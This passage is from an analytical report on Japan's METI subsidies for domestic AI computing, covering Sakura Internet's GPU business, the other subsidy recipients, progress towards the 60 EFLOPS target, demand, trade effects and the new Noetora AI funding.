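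The results for April–June 2026 fit that claim. GPU revenue was three and a half times what it had been a year earlier and made up 42% of the company's sales. Revenue per GPU had returned to about 0.87 million yen. But the fleet now included 1,500 B200s, which are faster and more expensive, so Sakura was still earning roughly a quarter less per unit of computing capacity than in mid-2024.

Sakura raised its operating profit forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5 to 2.5 billion yen, on sales of 45.5 billion. It expects 2.2 billion of that profit in the first half and only 0.3 billion in the second, when it plans to spend more on senior staff, sales and further GPUs. The improvement comes partly from renting out GPUs, but also from lower electricity costs than Sakura had expected and from recording some development costs for the government cloud as an asset instead of an immediate expense.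 Quarterly depreciation and lease costs within cost of sales rose from 2.0 to 3.0 billion yen between late 2025 and April–June 2026. Sakura incurs these costs whether or not customers use the machines, so another gap between large contracts would hurt profit more than the one in 2025 did.

Such a gap is a real possibility because the recovery depends on a few customers. One company rents a fifth of Sakura's GPUs and, on the estimate above, nearly a third of its computing capacity. The two public orders are worth 6.3 billion yen, about a third of the 18.4 billion yen in GPU revenue that Sakura forecast in April for the year to March 2027. Both orders end that month. Sakura has been trying to broaden its customer base by seeking smaller customers, adding resellers (including through a 2025 agreement with KDDI and Highreso) and renting out GPUs in smaller units. Customers of its main GPU product,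 Koukaryoku PHY, rent whole physical servers, which suits companies training large models. Koukaryoku DOK and Koukaryoku VRT let customers run software in containers or on virtual machines without renting a whole server.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is one of the few customers that Sakura names. In July 2026, Sakura announced that Sakana AI would use Koukaryoku PHY to develop a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), designed for agents that carry out tasks in Japan. The project is part of the fourth round of GENIAC, METI's programme for supporting developers of AI models. METI had this kind of use in mind when it subsidised the machines, but this means it is helping both the supplier and its customer.

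### Selection for the Government Cloud

On 27 March 2026 the Digital Agency confirmed Sakura Cloud as a full member of the Government Cloud, alongside the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Government Cloud is meant to host the core systems of more than 1,700 local authorities, which have to move these systems to common standards. The systems cover 20 kinds of work, such as resident records and taxes. The selection concerned Sakura's general cloud, which METI's February 2024 software award supports, and did not depend on its GPU clusters.

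So far the selection has brought Sakura more opportunity than income. Sakura expects cloud revenue to grow from 15.3 billion to 17.6 billion yen in the year to March 2027, a much smaller increase than it forecasts for GPUs. The government's first use of Sakura on the platform, announced in July 2026, was a trial of Japanese AI models in Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI system for officials.

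## The other recipients and the criticism of the programme

Sakura accounted for 69% of the subsidy total in the April 2024 round, but it accounts for 44% of the total across the six awards that METI charged to the same budget. On 10 May 2024, three weeks after announcing the April round, METI approved a plan from the telecoms company SoftBank with a maximum subsidy of 42.1 billion yen. Sakura and SoftBank together account for 80% of the six-award total.

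SoftBank's plan was the eleventh for cloud programs, and no more had followed by November 2026, according to Hamamoto's guide. One likely reason is that the money had almost run out. At the end of 2025, the cloud fund had only 3.9 billion yen that NEDO had not committed, according to METI's quarterly statement of fund balances, *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2022・2023・2024 に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高の公表*. Another award of Sakura's size would need a new budget.

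### What the other firms are building

| Recipient | Approved | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) | Hardware | Location | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 7 July 2023 | 5.3 | AI computing platform | Not stated | In use by May 2024 |
| GMO | 15 April 2024 | 1.93 | Nvidia H200 | Not stated | Launch planned for about December 2024 |
| KDDI | 19 April 2024 | 10.24 | Nvidia GB200 | Sakai, Osaka | Opening planned for early 2026 |
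| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 19 April 2024 | 7.70 | Nvidia H200 | Takamatsu, Kagawa | In service since December 2024 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 19 April 2024 | 2.56 | GPUs, type not stated | Not stated | Not known |
| SoftBank | 10 May 2024 | 42.1 | Nvidia GPUs | Not stated | Expansion announced in May 2024 |

The ceiling for SoftBank's first plan comes from Global Trade Alert. Two earlier recipients are missing from the table. The University of Tokyo received 4.2 billion yen towards a 127-qubit IBM quantum computer that it would share with companies such as Toyota and Mitsubishi Chemical, according to The Quantum Insider's *Japan Invests $32 Million (US) For Shared Quantum Computing* (2023). The other is Xeureka, a drug-discovery AI company that METI approved in November 2023. METI's list of approvals gives no amount for Xeureka, but the company's plan was one of the five earliest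 cloud plans, which shared a budget of 20 billion yen. The other four account for about 16.9 billion, so Xeureka's ceiling cannot be much above 3 billion.

SoftBank both supplies computing and uses it. A Jiji Press report in Arab News Japan said the company would spend the second subsidy on Nvidia chips for a supercomputer and let AI start-ups use it. On the day of the approval, its subsidiary SB Intuitions said in *Further Capital Spending and Expansion of AI Computing Platforms by SoftBank Corp* (2024) that it was using the platform to develop a 390-billion-parameter language model by March 2025. METI's rules allow this in-house use, although they favour capacity for outsiders. The public cannot see how SoftBank divides its machines between its own work and outside users.

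Highreso, a specialist GPU company with 111 staff, installed its H200s in a disused research facility in Takamatsu. Its *Corporate Profile* links METI's 7.7 billion yen to that site. The company has since opened data centres in two closed schools, at Genkai in August 2025 and Ayagawa in March 2026. The Genkai site uses entry-level GPUs for an image-generation service, so it adds little to Japan's capacity for training large models.

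KDDI, another telecoms company, agreed in April 2025 to buy a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, and convert it into an AI data centre. According to KDDI (2025), the site would use Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs in one rack, and open by March 2026. KDDI chose an old factory partly because it could reuse the building's large power supply and cooling water.

It is unclear how much of METI's money goes to Sakai. METI approved KDDI's plan a year before the purchase, and KDDI was already supplying GPUs to customers when it signed the deal. The company's slides for a 2025 Google Cloud event include plans to run Google's Gemini models in KDDI's data centre. This would let customers have their data processed in Japan, but they would still depend on an American company for the model.

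### The agreement between KDDI, Sakura and Highreso

METI encouraged the recipients to cooperate from the start. In 2024 it planned a study group in which they and AIST, the public research institute, would work on shared problems such as energy use and making their services compatible. Three of them went further on 11 April 2025, when KDDI, Sakura and Highreso signed a "basic agreement" on meeting demand for GPUs. (The English announcement, SAKURA internet (2025), followed only on 14 August, which is why the agreement is sometimes dated to that month.)

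The companies want to use each other's GPUs and refer customers to one another. Their machines suit different customers. KDDI's GB200s are meant for models with trillions of parameters, Sakura rents out clusters and single servers, and Highreso competes on price. A developer could test an idea cheaply at Highreso, then train the final model on KDDI's GB200s in Sakai. If one company had no free machines, it could send a customer to another instead of losing the business to a foreign cloud.

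The companies agreed to "jointly explore" the idea, but the announcement does not commit any of them to a quantity of GPUs, a price or a starting date. Data Center Dynamics' *KDDI, Sakura Internet, and Hi-Res to establish GPU system in Japan* called the deal a memorandum of understanding.

The companies justified the agreement by citing rapidly rising demand, but Sakura's GPU revenue halved in the quarter they signed it. Sharing can still help when one company's demand falls, because that company can use its idle machines to serve customers a full partner cannot. It helps much less if demand falls for all three at once. Closer cooperation could also weaken price competition among the three, which could hurt customers. METI refuses applications for joint supply plans that would raise prices unfairly, but this rule does not cover agreements that companies make later.

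### Progress towards 60 EFLOPS

METI aims for Japan to install a cumulative 60 EFLOPS of AI computing, equivalent to roughly 60,000 H100s, by the end of fiscal 2027 (March 2028). In September 2024, METI expected to reach this target through the subsidies and an expansion of ABCI, AIST's public AI computer, but gave no breakdown.

The subsidy cap allows a rough estimate of the minimum computing capacity in each company's plan. In the 2024 round, a large company could receive at most 2.57 billion yen per EFLOPS, so SoftBank's 42.1 billion yen implies that METI counted at least 16.4 EFLOPS in the company's plan. The same calculation gives about 4.0 EFLOPS for KDDI. Highreso is small enough to qualify for the one-half rate, so its 7.7 billion yen implies at least 2.0 EFLOPS.

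| Project | EFLOPS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura, both GPU plans | 18.9 | Company's plan |
| SoftBank, 2024 plan | 16.4 | Minimum implied by subsidy |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6.2 | Installed |
| KDDI | 4.0 | Minimum implied by subsidy |
| Highreso | 2.0 | Minimum implied by subsidy |
| GMO | 0.75 | Minimum for entry |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 0.75 | Minimum for entry |
| **Total** | **49.0** | |

The total is 11 EFLOPS short of the target, but companies could promise more than the minimum and the table leaves out SoftBank's 2023 machines, so the gap does not show that METI miscalculated. Highreso alone could close the gap. It plans to have 15 EFLOPS by fiscal 2027, which it advertises as a quarter of the government's target. But its subsidy appears to cover only a small part of that capacity, so it would have to fund most of the expansion in other ways.

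Installed capacity is much further behind. Sakura had roughly 7 EFLOPS in March 2026. ABCI 3.0, which started in January 2025 with 6,128 H200s, has 6.22 EFLOPS, according to AIST's *ABCI 3.0*. Together they provide about 13 EFLOPS, or 22% of the target. The rest depends mainly on SoftBank and Sakura. Sakura still has about 12 EFLOPS to install, and its latest slides show further GPU purchases spread over a period ending in March 2031. If Sakura takes much of that time, Japan will probably miss the target unless other companies build more than their subsidies imply.

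Because the target is cumulative, it could be met even if some of the 60 EFLOPS were no longer in use. METI set the minimum operating period for subsidised computers at three years because computing technology advances unusually fast. Highreso's first H200s could complete their three years in December 2027, three months before the target date.

### Whether Japanese providers can catch up

Miho Tanabe (2024), a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research, doubts that Japanese providers can soon match foreign ones. In *ガバメントクラウドは誰に任せるべきか*, a report on the Government Cloud, Tanabe cites the size of Sakura's investment plans as a sign of how much money and time catching up would take. Sakura could not compete with foreign providers on the size of its data centres or the range of its ready-made services, and it planned to fill the gaps in its cloud with products from Microsoft and other companies.

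The Digital Agency had also made it easier to apply. Until 2022, a single provider had to meet more than 300 conditions when it applied. In 2023 the agency kept the technical standards largely unchanged but allowed joint bids, third-party products and plans to meet the conditions by March 2026. Tanabe considered this necessary for any Japanese provider to qualify. Sakura has since met the conditions. Its selection shows that it can meet a fixed standard, but is weak evidence of how it compares with rivals that keep investing.

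METI agrees with much of this diagnosis, since its own case for the subsidies is based on the largest clouds' economies of scale. It presents the subsidies as a way to encourage companies to invest more of their own money, and it aims for domestic services that last, a less ambitious goal than matching Amazon or Microsoft.

The disagreement therefore depends on what the programme is for. Tanabe's point would be decisive if Japan wanted a rival to the American clouds, but it matters less if Japan only wants a smaller domestic service to fall back on. A small provider still has higher costs, and if customers will not pay for the extra security, the state may have to subsidise each new generation of machines.

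Highreso claims in its own brochure that it charges half as much as Amazon, Google and Microsoft by building simple data centres without the backup systems that general cloud customers need. Training an AI model can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so customers who train models can accept more interruptions. If the claim holds, scale matters less for plain GPU rental than for a complete cloud. However, the approach would not suit the public systems and infrastructure that METI wants to protect.

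Highreso also advertises prices that do not change with the exchange rate. Tanabe counts currency movements among the risks of foreign clouds, and a yen price protects customers from them during a contract. But Highreso buys Nvidia's chips, so a weaker yen could raise the cost of its next machines and eventually its prices.

Tanabe supports the case for some domestic capacity, and gives an example that METI's policy lacks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft and Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers in Russia, which shows that a cloud provider can restrict service to a whole country for political reasons. This is a weak precedent for Japan, because Japan is an American ally and the companies did not necessarily cut off existing customers. Another argument for domestic capacity is that American law allows the authorities to demand data that US-based providers hold abroad.

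### Whether demand will fill the machines

Toyo Keizai reported that Sakura had idle GPUs in 2025, which made demand a practical problem. METI's case for the subsidies rests on long-term growth in demand. In 2024 it cited a forecast that Japanese demand for generative AI would grow by about 47% a year until 2030, and it expected annual spending on AI servers and storage in Japan to triple from its 2023 level to about 1 trillion yen. Those figures include customers who choose foreign clouds, so they do not show that the subsidised companies will find enough business.

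Sakura earned 4.7 billion yen in April–June 2026 from about 7 EFLOPS, with every GPU reportedly in use by late July. At that rate, the 60 EFLOPS that METI is aiming for would have to earn roughly 160 billion yen a year. Highreso forecasts a Japanese GPU market of 131 billion yen in fiscal 2027, up from 43 billion in fiscal 2023. Some of the capacity does not need outside customers, because ABCI is public and SoftBank uses some of its machines itself. But the forecast still leaves little room for foreign providers. If METI reaches its target, prices will therefore probably fall or some machines will stand idle, unless the market grows faster than Highreso expects.

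METI at first paid for computing from foreign providers rather than domestic ones. The first round of GENIAC, its programme for AI developers, ran from February to August 2024 and used Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, with budgets of 8.45 billion and 1 billion yen. Sakura installed its first 2,000 H100s during the same months. The timing partly explains the choice, since METI sought applications for the Google capacity in late 2023, before Sakura's GPUs were available. GENIAC has since begun to support work on the subsidised clusters too, such as Sakana AI's project on Sakura's machines.

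### Effects on trade

Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, classifies Sakura's 2023 award and SoftBank's 2024 award as "certainly harmful", the harsher of its two negative categories, used for measures that almost certainly discriminate against foreign businesses. It lists Sakura's award as a grant to a single company and as affecting trade into Japan.

METI's rules support this classification. A recipient must charge less than the market price for comparable computers, so foreign clouds face a competitor that has to undercut them while the state pays up to half its costs. METI's supply policy includes a section on complying with international commitments, and foreign-owned companies can apply if they have a business base in Japan. But METI says the leading foreign clouds have no such base, so the rule currently excludes them.

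Global Trade Alert had recorded more than 70,000 harmful measures worldwide by September 2024, so the category covers many ordinary subsidies. The "harmful" label does not measure how much business foreign companies have lost. The effect on them is mixed, since the programme takes potential customers from American clouds but pays for large orders from Nvidia.

### A trillion yen for AI development

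On 30 June 2026 METI selected Noetora, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to develop Japanese AI with AIST. According to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*, METI will provide about 390 billion yen to Noetora and other organisations in fiscal 2026, and expects total support of about 1 trillion yen over five years. The first year's funding alone is more than three times the combined maximum of the six cloud awards from 2024.

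The cloud subsidies help companies buy computers that many developers can rent. Noetora's support comes from a separate programme for developing AI, especially "physical AI" that controls robots and other machines. Japan hopes its manufacturers' experience will help it compete with the United States and China in physical AI.

The new support adds to the cloud subsidies. In June 2025 METI already listed support for AI computing and for physical AI as separate measures. At the end of 2025 the cloud fund still held 82.7 billion yen, of which NEDO had committed 78.9 billion to existing recipients. The original budgets totalled 136.6 billion, which suggests that NEDO had paid out about 54 billion. It paid 24.2 billion yen in January–March 2025, according to METI, but only about 2.7 billion in the following nine months.

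METI's priority for new projects has moved from computers to the AI that runs on them. It has approved no cloud plan since May 2024, and little of the cloud fund remains. The earlier recipients could still benefit if Noetora rents their machines. SoftBank is in the strongest position because it is a core member of Noetora and also has up to 47.4 billion yen of METI support for its own computing platform.
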